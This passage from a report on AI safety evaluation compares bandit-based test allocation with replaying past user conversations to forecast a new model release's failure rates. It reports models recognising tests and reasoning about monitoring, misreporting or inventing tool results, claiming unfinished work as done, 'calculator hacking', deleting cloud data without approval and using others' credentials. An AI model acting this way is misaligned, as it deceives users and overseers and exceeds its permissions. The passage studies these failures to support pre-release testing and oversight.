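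The recordings may not contain that many. The best total for 100 trials is 470, which implies that between 70 and 92 of the recorded failures had an impact of 5. Scenarios had about 12 trials on average, so eight scenarios that always failed could account for all of them.

The problem could be worse in a live test. If one top-impact scenario failed every time, running it 50 times would earn the maximum 250 points but reveal only one weakness. The replay prevented this only because no scenario had more than 17 recorded trials. A team that wants to know where an agent fails needs a different score.

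*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a model's limited attempts among mathematics, coding and proof problems to solve as many different problems as possible. If nothing distinguishes the problems in advance, the best policy is to take turns among those still unsolved, because each failed attempt makes a problem look harder than the untried ones. Thompson sampling has no advantage over taking turns in this case.

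The same reasoning applies to a tester looking for failing scenarios of equal impact. Once a scenario has failed, the tester can set it aside. A scenario that has passed looks less likely to fail than an untried one, so the next trial should go to whichever remaining scenario has had the fewest trials, which spreads trials evenly over the scenarios that haven't failed. To do better, the tester needs information that distinguishes the scenarios, such as their impact, their features or an earlier model's results.

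*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) counted each failing task once and found a smaller gain on the original 50 airline tasks. It used published results for 26 agents to compare ways of choosing ten tasks. Random selection found 5.9 failures for the median agent, and the best methods found 8, or 36% more. No method could have done much better, because the median agent failed 60% of the tasks.

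The best methods in this comparison used task descriptions rather than earlier results, for example by asking a language model to rate each task's difficulty. One baseline used other agents' results and found 5.6 failures, slightly fewer than random choice. But it selected tasks that those agents solved about half the time rather than those they failed most often, so its result doesn't show how well an old list of failures would work.

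Targeting can look better per trial than per dollar. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, Asgari and colleagues' best method found 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27 for random choice. The harder tasks it chose cost more to run, about $80 compared with $45, so the method found only about 9% more failures per dollar. Maji and Chowdhury report a fivefold gain per dollar, but they counted only the cost of the simulated customer, not the agent's.

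### What a budget of 50 trials leaves out

Any policy with 50 trials leaves at least 20 of the 70 airline scenarios untested. The contextual policy probably left many more, because it used only 2.8% of its trials, or between one and two, on the scenarios that never failed in the recordings, which make up about a third of the total. A policy that sampled widely would probably have run more of those scenarios.

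Maji and Chowdhury count trials of these scenarios as waste, but a tester has to run a scenario to learn that it usually passes. A few passes are also weak evidence of safety. A scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 28% chance of passing 12 trials in a row, so some of the scenarios that never failed may have weaknesses. Maji and Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario as safe because an adaptive policy gave it few trials.

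A larger budget solves part of this problem. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes an adaptive method that had tried every prompt on three benchmarks after an average of two trials per prompt. On a jailbreak benchmark, it needed an average of four. If the airline scenarios behaved similarly, covering them all would take 140 to 280 trials.

The impact scores also determine which scenarios a policy neglects. A lookup task has an impact of 1, so even if it always failed, it would rank the same as an irreversible task that failed 20% of the time. An agent that read out another passenger's details during a lookup could do serious harm, but the failure would still score 1. A team can change the scores, but it has to anticipate the serious failures.

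The experiment was also unusually easy for an adaptive policy because GPT-4o failed about 43% of the recorded trials, so the policy could find a failing scenario almost at once and return to it. An agent that failed 2% of trials would produce about one failure in the first 50, which gives the policy little to learn from. The starting guess would then matter more, and an old release's results could supply it.

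### What a test across two releases would need

Maji and Chowdhury's policies learned about GPT-4o from GPT-4o's own trials, so the experiment shows how to find failures within one release but not whether one release's results help find them in the next.

To test that, researchers would need repeated trials of two successive releases on the same scenarios, with the same tools, simulated customers and definition of failure. Thompson sampling would start from the old release's failure rates and draw results only from the new one. The researchers would compare it with testing every scenario equally often and with two other versions of Thompson sampling, one that starts with no information and one that starts from a competitor's results. The main score should count each failing scenario once, and a separate score should count scenarios that only the new release fails.

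They would also have to decide how heavily to weigh the old results. Suppose a scenario failed all ten of its old trials and the developer has since fixed it. If every old trial counts fully, the scenario starts at Beta(11, 1), and it takes ten passes to bring the estimated failure rate down to 50%. If the ten trials count as only two, it starts at Beta(3, 1) and takes two passes. Giving old results less weight also makes it easier to notice when a scenario that used to pass becomes a hotspot.

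No published study appears to have run this comparison for agent failures. The closest is Bae's study, which used one model's past results to guide a related model's attempts at the same problems. On the hardest set, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Without those past results, no policy did better than attempting the problems in turn.

Thompson sampling lost this advantage when Bae added enough noise to the earlier results to lower their rank correlation with the true success rates to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a pretraining run but not their safety data correlated at 0.558, which would be high enough to keep the advantage. But that figure is corrected for noise, so a tester's list based on a few trials per scenario would correlate less. Bae's threshold also comes from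 tests of problem solving and could be different for finding failures.

Grading errors can also remove the advantage. It nearly disappeared when the grading program accepted 5% of wrong answers. A judge that wrongly marked 5% of an agent's passes as failures could have a similar effect, especially if real failures were rare.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tested adaptive methods on one agent as it changed. The agent answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers had run a 519-question benchmark on it 574 times in 52 days. She and Lin used the first 287 runs to learn how hard each question was and the other 287 to test several ways of estimating the full pass rate from fewer questions.

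Their simplest adaptive method was worse than random choice at small budgets. With 50 questions, its estimate was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for random choice. A more elaborate method, which allowed for several kinds of ability, beat random choice at every budget. The developers used a fixed set of questions spread across the range of difficulty instead of either method. The fixed set was easier to run and also beat random choice.

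She and Lin also tried skipping questions whose results had been stable over the previous week and assuming those results would stay the same. Even over a few weeks, this was less accurate than skipping questions at random. Its average error was 1.5 points when it ran 69% of the questions, compared with 0.9 for a random 67%. The method still ranked the runs accurately, so most of its errors were probably in the same direction, as they would be if the agent had been steadily improving.

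These results concern estimation, and She and Lin did not measure how well any method finds new failures. They suggest that the agent changed little from day to day during the study, but a new release could change it much more. They recommend relearning the difficulties after any material change to the model, prompts or tools, and running the full benchmark periodically to check the estimates.

### How many trials each area needs

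*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) offers some evidence about the minimum number of trials each area needs. Saban took 1,253 benchmark tasks that at least one leading model had failed and grouped them into 25 clusters, mainly by which of 18 models failed each task. Saban wanted to rank a model's clusters from weakest to strongest using a small sample of tasks.

One plan gave every cluster the same number of tasks, and the other gave each cluster at least three and divided the rest in proportion to cluster size. Neither plan favoured clusters that seemed likely to fail, so the comparison did not test targeting. The table shows how well each plan recovered the true ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

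| Tasks in the sample | Equal number per cluster | Minimum of three, then by size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 250 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Saban concludes that allocation by size is essential at small budgets, but the first two rows cannot support this. A minimum of three tasks in each of 25 clusters requires 75 tasks, and a sample of ten can meet that minimum in only three clusters. A score of 0.94 from ten tasks can't describe a ranking of all 25. The score probably left out clusters with too few tasks, which would also explain why equal allocation has scores of exactly zero even though one task per cluster gives some information.

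A minimum of three trials per area is enough to separate areas with very different failure rates, but areas with similar rates need many more. If one area fails 80% of the time and another 20%, a tester who runs one trial in each has a 64% chance of ranking them correctly, and most of the other outcomes are ties. With three trials each, the chance of a correct ranking rises to 90%.

The scores in the table also come from clusters that Saban built using the tested model's own results, which a tester doesn't yet have for a new release. When Saban left the tested model out of the clustering, the score for ten tasks fell from 0.94 to 0.33. With 50 tasks, the score was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random choice and 0.64 for a sample balanced across the source benchmarks. By 100 tasks, the balanced sample did about as well as the clusters.

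Running each of the 70 airline scenarios three times would take 210 trials. With only 50 trials, a tester can run at most 16 scenarios three times each. It therefore makes sense to group similar scenarios first, perhaps into cancellations, baggage changes and other operations, and then run different scenarios within each group instead of repeating one. Maji and Chowdhury likewise suggest sharing evidence between related scenarios, since those involving the same operation may fail for the same reason.

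## Replaying past conversations to test the next release

A company with a popular chatbot can also choose tests without a record of old failures, by taking a random sample of users' conversations with the old release and having the new one answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI and called it deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Each area gets trials in proportion to how often users bring it up, regardless of how well the old release did there.

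### How a replay works

The researchers pick a user's message at random from a recent conversation and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply. The unreleased model then writes a new reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For kinds already listed, a grading model labels each reply, and the share it flags is the forecast for the new release. After the release, the researchers grade a sample of the model's real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates.

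The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models that reason before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Software first removed identifying details. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 cover harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly cover dishonest conduct, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

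The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the model came out, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

### Did a problem get better or worse?

OpenAI's usual test for harmful content is a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models answered badly. The set covers nine of the 20 categories. Across three updates, the real failure rate in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the hard prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Over all 20 categories, the replays were right 84% of the time.

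The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases in which the two methods disagreed. The replays were right in all five, but three concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the hard prompts, so the hard prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the replays were right in nine out of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven out of ten.

Extremism also shows why the hard prompts did badly. They come from a narrow set of situations that earlier models handled poorly. A new release can improve in those situations without improving much elsewhere, and the list of old hotspots then loses its value. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the hard prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 failed none, but in real use the failure rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The replays had forecast 12.0. A team that relied on the hard prompts would have thought the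 problem was solved.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Another weakness of many standard tests is that a model can tell they are tests. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from every group of standard tests, which included coding tasks, competition mathematics and tests for scheming. It mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a rate of 5.1% for replays. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

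The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these figures and the 54% as results for standard tests in general, but they come from different tests. The hard prompts behind the 54% come from real conversations, and OpenAI says tests built from real conversations don't have the recognition problem. The narrow choice of prompts therefore explains the 54% better than recognition does.

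A model that can identify a test when asked may not have noticed it while working. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of records, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. A broader category, reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored, appeared in 62% to 76% of the test records, compared with 0.12% in real use.

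Detecting a test may make a model behave worse, as AISI suspected with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about grading and oversight respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank two releases correctly and still give the wrong failure rate for both.

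### How accurate the forecast rates were

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for nine of the 20 categories. The first five rows are the five most common categories for both models.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast from replays | GPT-5.4, actual |
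|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts the model doubts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
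| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not. That mismatch caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, and the researchers suspect it arose because the replay software differed from the live product. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's contributed less to the errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would still have been about 2.5-fold.

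### What the rates show about persistence

The five most common failure categories in GPT-5.2 were also the five most common in GPT-5.4, where they made up 79% of flagged failures. By chance, only one or two would have stayed in the top five. Among the nine categories that the hard prompts cover, sexual content and harassment were the two most common in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while third place alternated between hate and violent crime.

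Individual rates were much less stable, and 11 of the 20 changed by a factor of about 1.5 or more. For example, the rate of misreported tool results tripled. A tester with only GPT-5.2's rates would have known which categories to watch but not which would get worse.

Williams and colleagues had expected the replays to forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's would continue, but their results did not support this. The replay forecasts were closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. On a logarithmic scale, which stops the largest categories from dominating, GPT-5.4's rates correlate at 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates and at 0.88 with the replay forecasts. The replays helped mainly where rates had changed a lot. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only three of the other nine.

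Part of this persistence comes from which subjects users raise. The rates divide failures in each category by all replies, not just replies on that subject, so a category ranks high if people raise it often, even if the model usually handles it well. The categories are also broad, so the rate for harassment could stay steady even if the prompts that cause those failures changed completely.

For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came with new releases. OpenAI sometimes changed the models' standing instructions between releases, which may explain some of the weekly variation. A team that compares one week of each release could easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for the effect of the update.

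A later forecast also suggests continuity between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted about as much harmful content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. Only two changes in harmful content were statistically significant: a 40% rise in sexual content and a roughly 40% fall in bad responses about mental health. The test used a threshold of 0.1 with no correction for multiple comparisons, so it would flag about one in ten unchanged categories. The forecast is also hard to trust because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

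### A failure that no old list contained

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a list of GPT-5's failures could not have included it. But the conversations with GPT-5 included requests that could trigger it. When Williams and colleagues replayed those conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found the behaviour, and they conclude that the audit would have found it before release. This is encouraging but limited evidence that an audit would catch a new failure, because OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking and it was common in GPT-5.1.

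The same method later reproduced only about a twentieth of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. OpenAI reports none in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The pipeline has changed since that underestimate, but until OpenAI publishes rates from real use, the result is weak evidence that the behaviour has gone.

### Failures too rare to appear

A random sample contains few examples of a rare failure, and often none. If failures occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

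95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 100,000 replays without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000. To rule out a failure that occurs once in ten million replies, a team would need about 30 million replays without a failure. A run of one million would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. The bound assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches half, the bound doubles to 6 / n.

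New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to rule out because a single odd reply may go unnoticed in an audit. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reveal a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. From about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, they therefore concluded only that no new kind occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, whereas the simple bound would have given once in 233,000.

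### New uses and outside testers

Old conversations show what people did with the old model, so few will contain tasks that become possible with the new release, such as booking travel or running for hours unattended. Users may also respond differently to the new model, which the method misses because it regenerates only one reply. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

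WildChat, a public dataset of chats from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication, gives some idea of how much outdated conversations matter. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the method did worst on the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

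For testers outside the company, WildChat may still be the best substitute for private logs. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 of its prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented conversations, and the two rankings correlated at 0.97. They are unsure why. Common failures may largely determine both scores, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious ones.

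### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

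They tested the imitation on tasks from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. A judge model had to identify which of two endings to the same task was real and which was simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol itself as the judge, the figure was 42%. The agent may also detect that the task is artificial from small inconsistencies in the simulated results, and OpenAI expects newer models to get better at detecting them.

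The forecasts for agents have passed at least one rough check. Replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol.

### Using a random sample and a targeted set together

Suppose one in 1,000 chatbot conversations concerns drug doses, and the rate of dangerous answers in those conversations rises from 1% in the old release to 2% in the new one. If a team replays 100,000 random conversations, about 100 will concern doses. The new release will fail about two of those, where the old one would have failed about one, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

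The team then draws 2,000 past conversations about doses at random and replays them with both releases. The new release fails about 40 (2%) and the old one about 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The replays alone don't show how common the problem would be in ordinary use, because they cover only conversations about doses. In the first sample, 0.1% of conversations concerned doses, so the new release would give about two dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations (0.1% × 2%).

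This works only because the team chose the dose conversations at random. If it had picked 2,000 that were difficult for the old release, the failure rate might be 15%, and multiplying that by 0.1% would greatly overstate the risk to users. The team could still use the difficult set to check whether the developer had fixed the known failures. If it had chosen those conversations with known probabilities, it could also reweight the results, as in active testing.

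The random sample can also reveal problems unrelated to doses. A new failure as common as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4 would appear about 35 times in 100,000 faithful replays, but the dose conversations might never trigger it. Once the audit has found such a failure, the team can build a targeted set for it to run on later releases.

Neither sample would contain many users who deliberately attack the model, so OpenAI presents deployment simulation as an addition to adversarial testing. OpenAI also gives auditing agents a large computing budget to alter tasks until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in existing tests, OpenAI builds a fixed test for it and uses that test to compare models.
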